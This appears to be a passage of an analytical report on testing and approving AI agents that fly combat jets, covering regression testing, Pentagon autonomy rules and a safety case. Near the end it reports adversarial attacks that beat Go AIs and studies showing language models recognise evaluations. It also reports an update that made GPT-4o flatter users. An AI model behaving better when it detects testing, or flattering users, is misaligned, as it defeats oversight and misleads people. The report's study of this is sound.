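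Simulators can repeat a scenario far more often than aircraft can fly it. McMullen told King that VENOM's engineers can run one scenario 1,000 times, study how the agent's decisions vary and recommend improvements to the developers. He did not say how many of those runs went well. If all 1,000 did, the engineers could be 95% confident that the agent fails in at most about 0.3% of runs of that scenario. A million successful runs would lower that limit to 0.0003%.

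Both figures apply only to failures that the simulator can reproduce. If the simulated radar never reports a target that isn't there, an agent that chases false targets will pass any number of runs. Repeated runs of one scenario also provide little evidence about others, so running a thousand different scenarios once each may reveal more than running one a thousand times.

### What an update does to these numbers

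The calculation for 21 flights assumes that p stays the same, but p may change when the software does. In the extreme case, every flight uses a new version, so each version has only one clean flight, which the table shows is little evidence about that version. The 13% bound still applies to the average failure rate of all the versions flown, but the Air Force will want to know the failure rate of the latest one.

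Earlier flights still provide some evidence about an updated agent, because engineers usually keep most of what worked and make changes to improve it. If the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the old record applies in full, but whether it is that safe is what testers are trying to establish. The ACE flights also became harder over time, so the early ones would provide little evidence about nose-to-nose passes even if the agent had stayed the same.

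The most thorough response to an update is to repeat every test. Testers then don't have to guess what the retraining affected, and all the evidence is about the software they intend to use. With overnight updates, they can rerun every test in simulation but not in flight, since repeating 21 flights for each new version would have stopped the ACE campaign.

A cheaper option is to repeat only selected tests, which is how most *regression testing* works. In ordinary software, engineers can trace which functions depend on the lines they changed and test those. They can't do this after retraining an agent. A change meant to improve its attacks might also alter how it recovers from a dive, because the same weights help to produce both. Testers can still repeat the scenarios that earlier versions failed and the manoeuvres in which a failure would be worst, and add some tests at random. They can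 also feed recorded flight data to the old and new versions and examine where their commands differ. This comparison is quick, but it covers only situations that an earlier flight reached.

An agent's design can help preserve test evidence after an update. The AlphaDogfight runner-up used one network to select among several others. Its designers could add another network to fill a gap in its skills without retraining the existing ones, which would behave as before whenever they were in control. But the designers would have to retrain the selecting network to use the new one, and it might then switch control at moments when the old agent never did. Testers could concentrate on those switches.

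Selected tests can miss a change that nobody thought to look for. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that did well in the company's usual evaluations but flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured flattery. OpenAI could restore the old version after users complained, but fighter testers need to find such a change before it leads to a collision.

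The last choice is to keep the safety limits fixed and, after each update, prove only that they still work. Run time assurance makes this possible because its filter works the same way whichever agent is flying. The Guardrails tests on the X-62A that Singletary and colleagues describe would remain useful for each new agent, even though a human pilot flew them. This is the best basis for flying a new agent the morning after it was trained.

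Even so, testers need to do some checks on the new agent. A larger network may take longer to compute its commands, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a command that arrives too early or too late can make flight unstable. They require the agent, the filter and the aircraft to use the same clock, and the agent to send a default command if it develops a fault. Testers can check both on the ground after every update. They also need separate tests of how well the new agent fights, which the filter can't measure.

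These choices work best together. Fixed limits can justify the next flight with a pilot on board, and a large set of simulated tests can run overnight to catch any skills the agent lost in an update. Before the Air Force relies on an agent without a pilot on board, it should stop changing that version, repeat the full set of tests, and count flight hours only from the day the changes stopped.

### What the Pentagon requires

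The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets rules for changes made after a weapon's first operational tests. Testers must check that a change has not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible. They must also identify any new *operating states*, which the directive defines broadly as values that reflect the system's status. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can require extra tests of each new or revised state. If a change affects how the system moves between states, the whole system may need operational testing again.

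This rule is close to a policy of fixed limits plus selected tests. It suits software with distinct modes, such as searching, attacking and returning to base, because engineers can list the modes and see whether an update added one. But a retrained network might behave differently within the same modes. Read narrowly, the rule would not cover that change, although the general duty to check safety features would still apply.

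An autonomous weapon that has passed the directive's senior review needs another one if its algorithms "substantially differ" from those approved, so much that the approval no longer applies. The directive does not set a threshold. One night of retraining would probably not reach it, but a hundred might. Reviewers should compare each new version with the one they approved, because comparing it only with the previous version could miss the accumulated change.

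The directive excludes unarmed platforms, and its rules on later changes apply only after operational tests, so those rules probably do not cover nightly software changes to the VENOM jets. They will matter for armed CCA jets that use software developed on the VENOM jets.

### How fast to update

Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, argued for speed. Until an agent flies, he told Copp, "it's all guesswork", and the longer it takes to find out what is wrong, the longer it takes to get something useful. The X-62A team put data from real flights back into the simulator, where the agents learned from it. Each cycle can make the simulator, and so every later simulated test, more realistic. A slow process may also leave a known fault in the aircraft for months while a correction waits for approval. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service, the directive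 requires testers to have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

However, every update replaces software that has some track record with software that has less. A correction can introduce a new fault, and a team that uploads software at the end of the runway has little time to look for one. Training an agent on flight data also makes the agent harder to test fairly, because it may do well in conditions it has practised and badly in others. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some flights out of the training data and using them only for testing.

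The ACE record is good evidence that a team can update agents overnight and fly them safely with two pilots and several automatic limits on board. It is much weaker evidence about the agents themselves, because they kept changing while the pilots and limits stayed in place. The case for updating quickly is therefore strongest during development, when the crew can end a test at any moment. It is weaker once the pilot leaves, but it still has some force. The six VENOM jets would need two years of flying with unchanged software to show fewer than one loss per 1,000 hours, and by then an opponent may have radars, missiles and tactics that the agent has never encountered.

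## Deciding whether the software may fly without a pilot

Before an AI agent can fly a combat jet with nobody on board, different people must approve the jet for different purposes. Approval for a test flight is weak evidence that the Air Force could send the same software to a squadron, and neither approval determines whether the software may choose targets.

### Three separate approvals

| Decision | Who makes it | Main evidence |
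|---|---|---|
| Clearance for a test flight | Commanders of the test organisation, after a safety review, with an engineering release for the modified aircraft | The test plan, the known hazards, the automatic limits and the pilot's means of recovery |
| Airworthiness of a fielded aircraft | The Air Force's technical airworthiness authority, or engineers to whom it delegates the decision | Design analysis, ground tests and flight tests of a stated configuration |
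| Approval of an autonomous weapon | Three senior Pentagon officials, before development and again before fielding | Realistic tests, a legal review, and how people will control the use of force |

The VENOM flights needed only clearance for testing. Commanders can clear a test flight with a poorly understood agent because the jet stays over a test range and a pilot can end the experiment. Ordinary squadrons will fly a fielded jet for years, in weather and places that testers did not choose.

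An airworthiness review covers whether an agent flies the aircraft safely, for example without overstressing the wings. It doesn't cover the choice of targets, so an agent that flies smoothly could pass even if it shoots at a friendly jet.

### Why aviation software standards fit a trained network badly

Makers of airliner software generally follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that military programmes often borrow. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and the code back to a requirement. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "if the jet is below 1,000 feet and descending, pull up", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the height condition false, and one with only the descent condition false.

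A trained network can pass this kind of test very easily, because a single input may run every line of its code. The branches that matter occur in the network's calculations. In a common design, each unit passes on a positive value and outputs zero otherwise, so a network with 512 such units has up to 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴) patterns of active and inactive units. Many of these patterns never occur in practice, but testers have no manageable list of those that do.

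Civil regulators are working on a substitute. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance" in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). Under this approach, developers define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, test the model on data kept out of training, and check that it still behaves the same on the aircraft's computer. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE (G-34/WG-114) was still drafting a more detailed process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, in 2025.

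Even when complete, these documents will be poorly suited to an air-combat agent. EASA's 2024 guidance covers models that assist or work with a person, and it leaves reinforcement learning for later. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no fixed data set for a reviewer to inspect, because the simulator produces new situations in response to the agent's actions. The reviewer would have to judge the simulator instead. Civil rules don't bind the Air Force, but without them it has no accepted civil method to adopt.

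### What Directive 3000.09 asks

As Lawfare explains, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons sets out when a system needs review beyond the usual acquisition steps. It does not ban any type of weapon. The added reviews take place before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

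Whether a CCA jet needs these reviews depends on whether an operator selects its targets. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and a particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as such a group. A pilot could therefore point a CCA jet at four enemy fighters and let a learned agent decide which to attack, when and how, and the jet might still count as semi-autonomous. It would then need thorough testing but not the senior review. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

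Both kinds of weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or request further input from an operator. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, reviewers must confirm that someone will monitor for changes in its surroundings, data and use that could make it fail.

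These demands are sensible for a learned system, but the directive calls for "sufficient confidence" and leaves the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to later work. It also requires technologies that relevant personnel can audit and explain, which is hard to reconcile with a neural network that nobody can interpret. An agency could meet this requirement modestly, by recording what the agent sensed and did, or ambitiously, by explaining why the agent did it, but only the recording looks achievable for the agents that fly today.

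In its best-known phrase, the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders might exercise this judgment by deciding where the weapon goes, what it may attack and for how long. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Evidence from testing is important because a commander can't sensibly decide whether to send an agent somewhere without knowing how it behaves there.

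### The fight over the rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for them. Its definition of "robustness" is stricter than much of the 2023 directive because it includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions", which no test programme could fully demonstrate for a learned agent.

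A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked how the Pentagon would protect American troops and whether it briefs allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. He also worried that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident, to get an ally to close its bases or airspace to American forces. An ordinary reliability test wouldn't measure that risk, because the risk depends on what an adversary could make the weapon do.

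The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, although the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it.

Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June. The bill would write the existing review process into law and require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon and records of how it selected targets. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could be especially useful for aircraft, because a small fleet may go years without a crash but have many near misses that testers can learn from.

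The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would be stricter than the directive in starting reviews before prototyping and making each verification expire after three years, though that is a long time for software that engineers can retrain overnight. The bill would be looser in letting a single under secretary do the verifying, in consultation with the vice chairman before fielding, where the directive requires three officials to agree. A "substantially similar" variant would share the original's verification.

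The bill would also make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees the Pentagon's realistic weapons tests, responsible for ensuring that these systems work against adaptive adversaries. But the administration's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reports. The office also decides how much new testing a changed weapon needs, so a much smaller staff would probably have to accept more of the developers' evidence without checking it.

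The Senate text then stalled for reasons unrelated to AI. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July over objections to the Iran war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version 216–212 on 22 July (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). The House committee's draft would have required the Pentagon to update the directive but left it more discretion than the Senate text did. Neither version appears to have become law by early December.

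### The case for moving faster

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also gets people killed. If uncrewed jets aren't ready when a war starts, pilots will fly the dangerous missions, and an opponent less scrupulous about testing may have more aircraft in the air. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee shares the White House's concern about delay, complaining of the "lagging pace" at which the military buys new technology. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the new command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

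An agent should therefore be compared with whatever the military would otherwise use, and it doesn't have to be perfect to be better. Coons and Reed make a similar comparison in their bill, which would exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors if the defence secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days.

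This argument is much stronger for crashes than for attacks on the wrong target. Losing an uncrewed jet over empty land costs money, and the Air Force could reasonably accept more such losses to keep pilots out of danger. But an agent that attacks a friendly aircraft endangers people who never agreed to that tradeoff. A sensible policy for moving quickly would relax the standard for losing the jet long before the standard for using weapons.

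It's also hard to tell how much time the reviews take. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon has released little about which weapons have gone through them. If the Pentagon published how long each review took and what the reviewers changed, outsiders could check whether the main delay comes from the directive or from funding, factories and flight testing.

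### What VENOM can still influence

Development of the uncrewed jets has moved ahead of the programme that was meant to inform it. The first CCA prototype flew in August 2025, about eleven months before an AI agent first controlled a VENOM F-16. In June 2026, the month the modified F-16s first flew, the Air Force announced CCA production contracts and six suppliers of autonomy software. A live-fire test followed in July. VENOM's flights with AI agents came too late to shape the first airframes or the choice of those suppliers.

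VENOM's tests can still shape the software. The Air Force wants its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) to use a common interface so that it can replace one company's mission software without redesigning the aircraft. VENOM could fly several suppliers' agents in the same F-16 and the same scenarios, which would compare them more fairly than tests on different jets. It could also help the Air Force decide which tasks to withhold from the first CCA units. Combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft seems the most promising area for VENOM to test, since DARPA's AIR programme has yet to test it on the F-16s and early CCA units are unlikely to have mastered it.

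VENOM will have less influence as more squadrons form, because once crews have built their tactics around one agent, replacing it means retraining the crews as well as the software.

### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, a General Atomics YFQ-42A, one of the CCA prototypes, crashed. Its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Flights resumed by 21 May, after engineers changed the software.

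An autopilot needs these figures to calculate how far to move the control surfaces. If a hypothetical 10,000-pound aircraft balances six inches from the point used in its autopilot's calculations, gravity produces 5,000 pound-feet of turning force that the calculations don't include. Close to the ground, the autopilot may have little time to correct the error.

The crash is poor evidence about learned combat agents, because the fault was in conventional software that people wrote and could correct. An agent's bad behavior may not come from a single faulty calculation, and retraining might remove it in the scenarios that engineers try but not in others.

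But the accident is relevant to how much of the evidence from VENOM applies to a CCA jet. While the F-16's flight control computer has been used for decades, the software underneath the agent on a CCA jet is also new. A safety filter that relies on the wrong weight could likewise calculate a recovery turn the aircraft cannot fly.

### A safety case for removing the pilot

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an agent moving from VENOM to an uncrewed jet, the main claim might be that one fixed version of the software can fly one type of jet, on stated missions and under a named supervisor, with an acceptably low risk to people. Without those restrictions, nobody could say what evidence would be enough. This claim might rest on five supporting claims.

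| Claim | Evidence from F-16 tests | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits hold on the new jet | Guardrails flights on the X-62A and hardware-in-the-loop tests for VENOM | The same tests on the new airframe |
| The agent flies the new jet well | AI-controlled flights on VENOM | A checked simulator of the new jet, then flights over an empty range |
| Its sensors give it an adequate picture | Infrared intercepts by the X-62A | Trials with the new jet's sensors, decoys and bad weather |
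| It stays safe if jamming cuts off its supervisor | Little, because the safety pilot is on board | Flights in which testers cut the radio link without warning |
| It copes with opponents who adapt | Little that is public | Skilled teams with time and rewards for beating it |

All five have to hold. If a reviewer gave each one a 95% chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 77% (0.95⁵). In practice they are linked, since jamming can affect both the sensors and the supervisor.

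The change of aircraft is the easiest gap to close. An agent trained on an F-16 has learned how quickly an F-16 rolls, slows down and gains speed, and the same command produces a different path on another jet. Engineers can measure the new jet, retrain the agent and fly it without a pilot over empty land. But retraining would produce a new agent, so much of VENOM's flight record would be only indirect evidence about it.

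Sensors are a harder problem. The X-62A's infrared intercepts of a T-38 are encouraging, but an infrared sensor measures direction to a heat source, not distance. One way to estimate distance is to fly sideways and see how much the direction changes. For a stationary target at distance r, a sideways movement b and a small angular error δθ (in radians), the error in the estimated distance is roughly

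δr = r²·δθ / b

With b = 1 nautical mile and an angular error of 0.001 radians, the distance error is about 0.1 nautical miles at a range of 10 nautical miles, but 1.6 at a range of 40. A moving target makes the problem harder. Testers would therefore learn fairly little about combat beyond visual range from success against one training jet at close range, even if opponents never dropped flares or hid behind cloud.

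Jamming can also cut an agent off from its supervisor. If the agent always breaks off when this happens, an opponent with a good jammer can stop every attack, but if it continues, the supervisor can no longer correct a mistake. Under the directive, the agent could continue as long as it stayed within the time, area and other limits its commander set. Testers should treat those limits as part of the software and check what the agent does when a target crosses the boundary of the permitted area while contact is lost.

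Testing seems weakest against adaptive opponents, because they will search for whatever the simulator left out. Programs for the board game Go have a similar problem, in that they play far better than any human but lose to certain odd strategies. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tried three defences. Some stopped the known attacks, but none held up against newly trained attackers.

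The agent may be harder to exploit than the Go programs were, because an attacker may not get thousands of practice games against it and physics rules out many strange moves. But an attacker could get that practice from a captured jet or stolen software, and the Go programs had perfect information, which no fighter has. Before fielding an agent, the Air Force should pay independent teams to train opponents against that exact version, and it should assume they will find a weakness.

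### Which AI safety arguments apply

Most of these weak links are forms of distribution shift, a central worry in AI safety. The problem is especially serious here because an enemy actively chooses the new conditions the software faces. Incomplete specifications are also a problem. Engineers can give an agent a rule such as "stay above 5,000 feet", but they have no formula for an appropriate level of human judgement or an acceptable risk to bystanders. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* similarly complains that the defence bill requires human judgement without detailing what it would look like.

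A third worry is that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, but this is much less of a concern for a narrow flight agent. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked language models to tell test transcripts from real use. The best model scored 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Their training data included a great deal of text about AI testing. A flight agent that receives speeds, angles and distances, and was trained only to win fights, has no evident way to represent the idea of an evaluation and no evident reason to hide anything from its evaluators.

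The narrow agent could still behave differently in tests for a more ordinary reason. If one of its inputs always shows that weapons are simulated, or if test flights always stay inside the same boundaries, training may make its good behaviour depend on those signals. Testers can check for this by changing such inputs in simulation and comparing the agent's commands. The stronger worry would return if the Air Force had a general language model plan the mission and left only the flying to the narrow agent.
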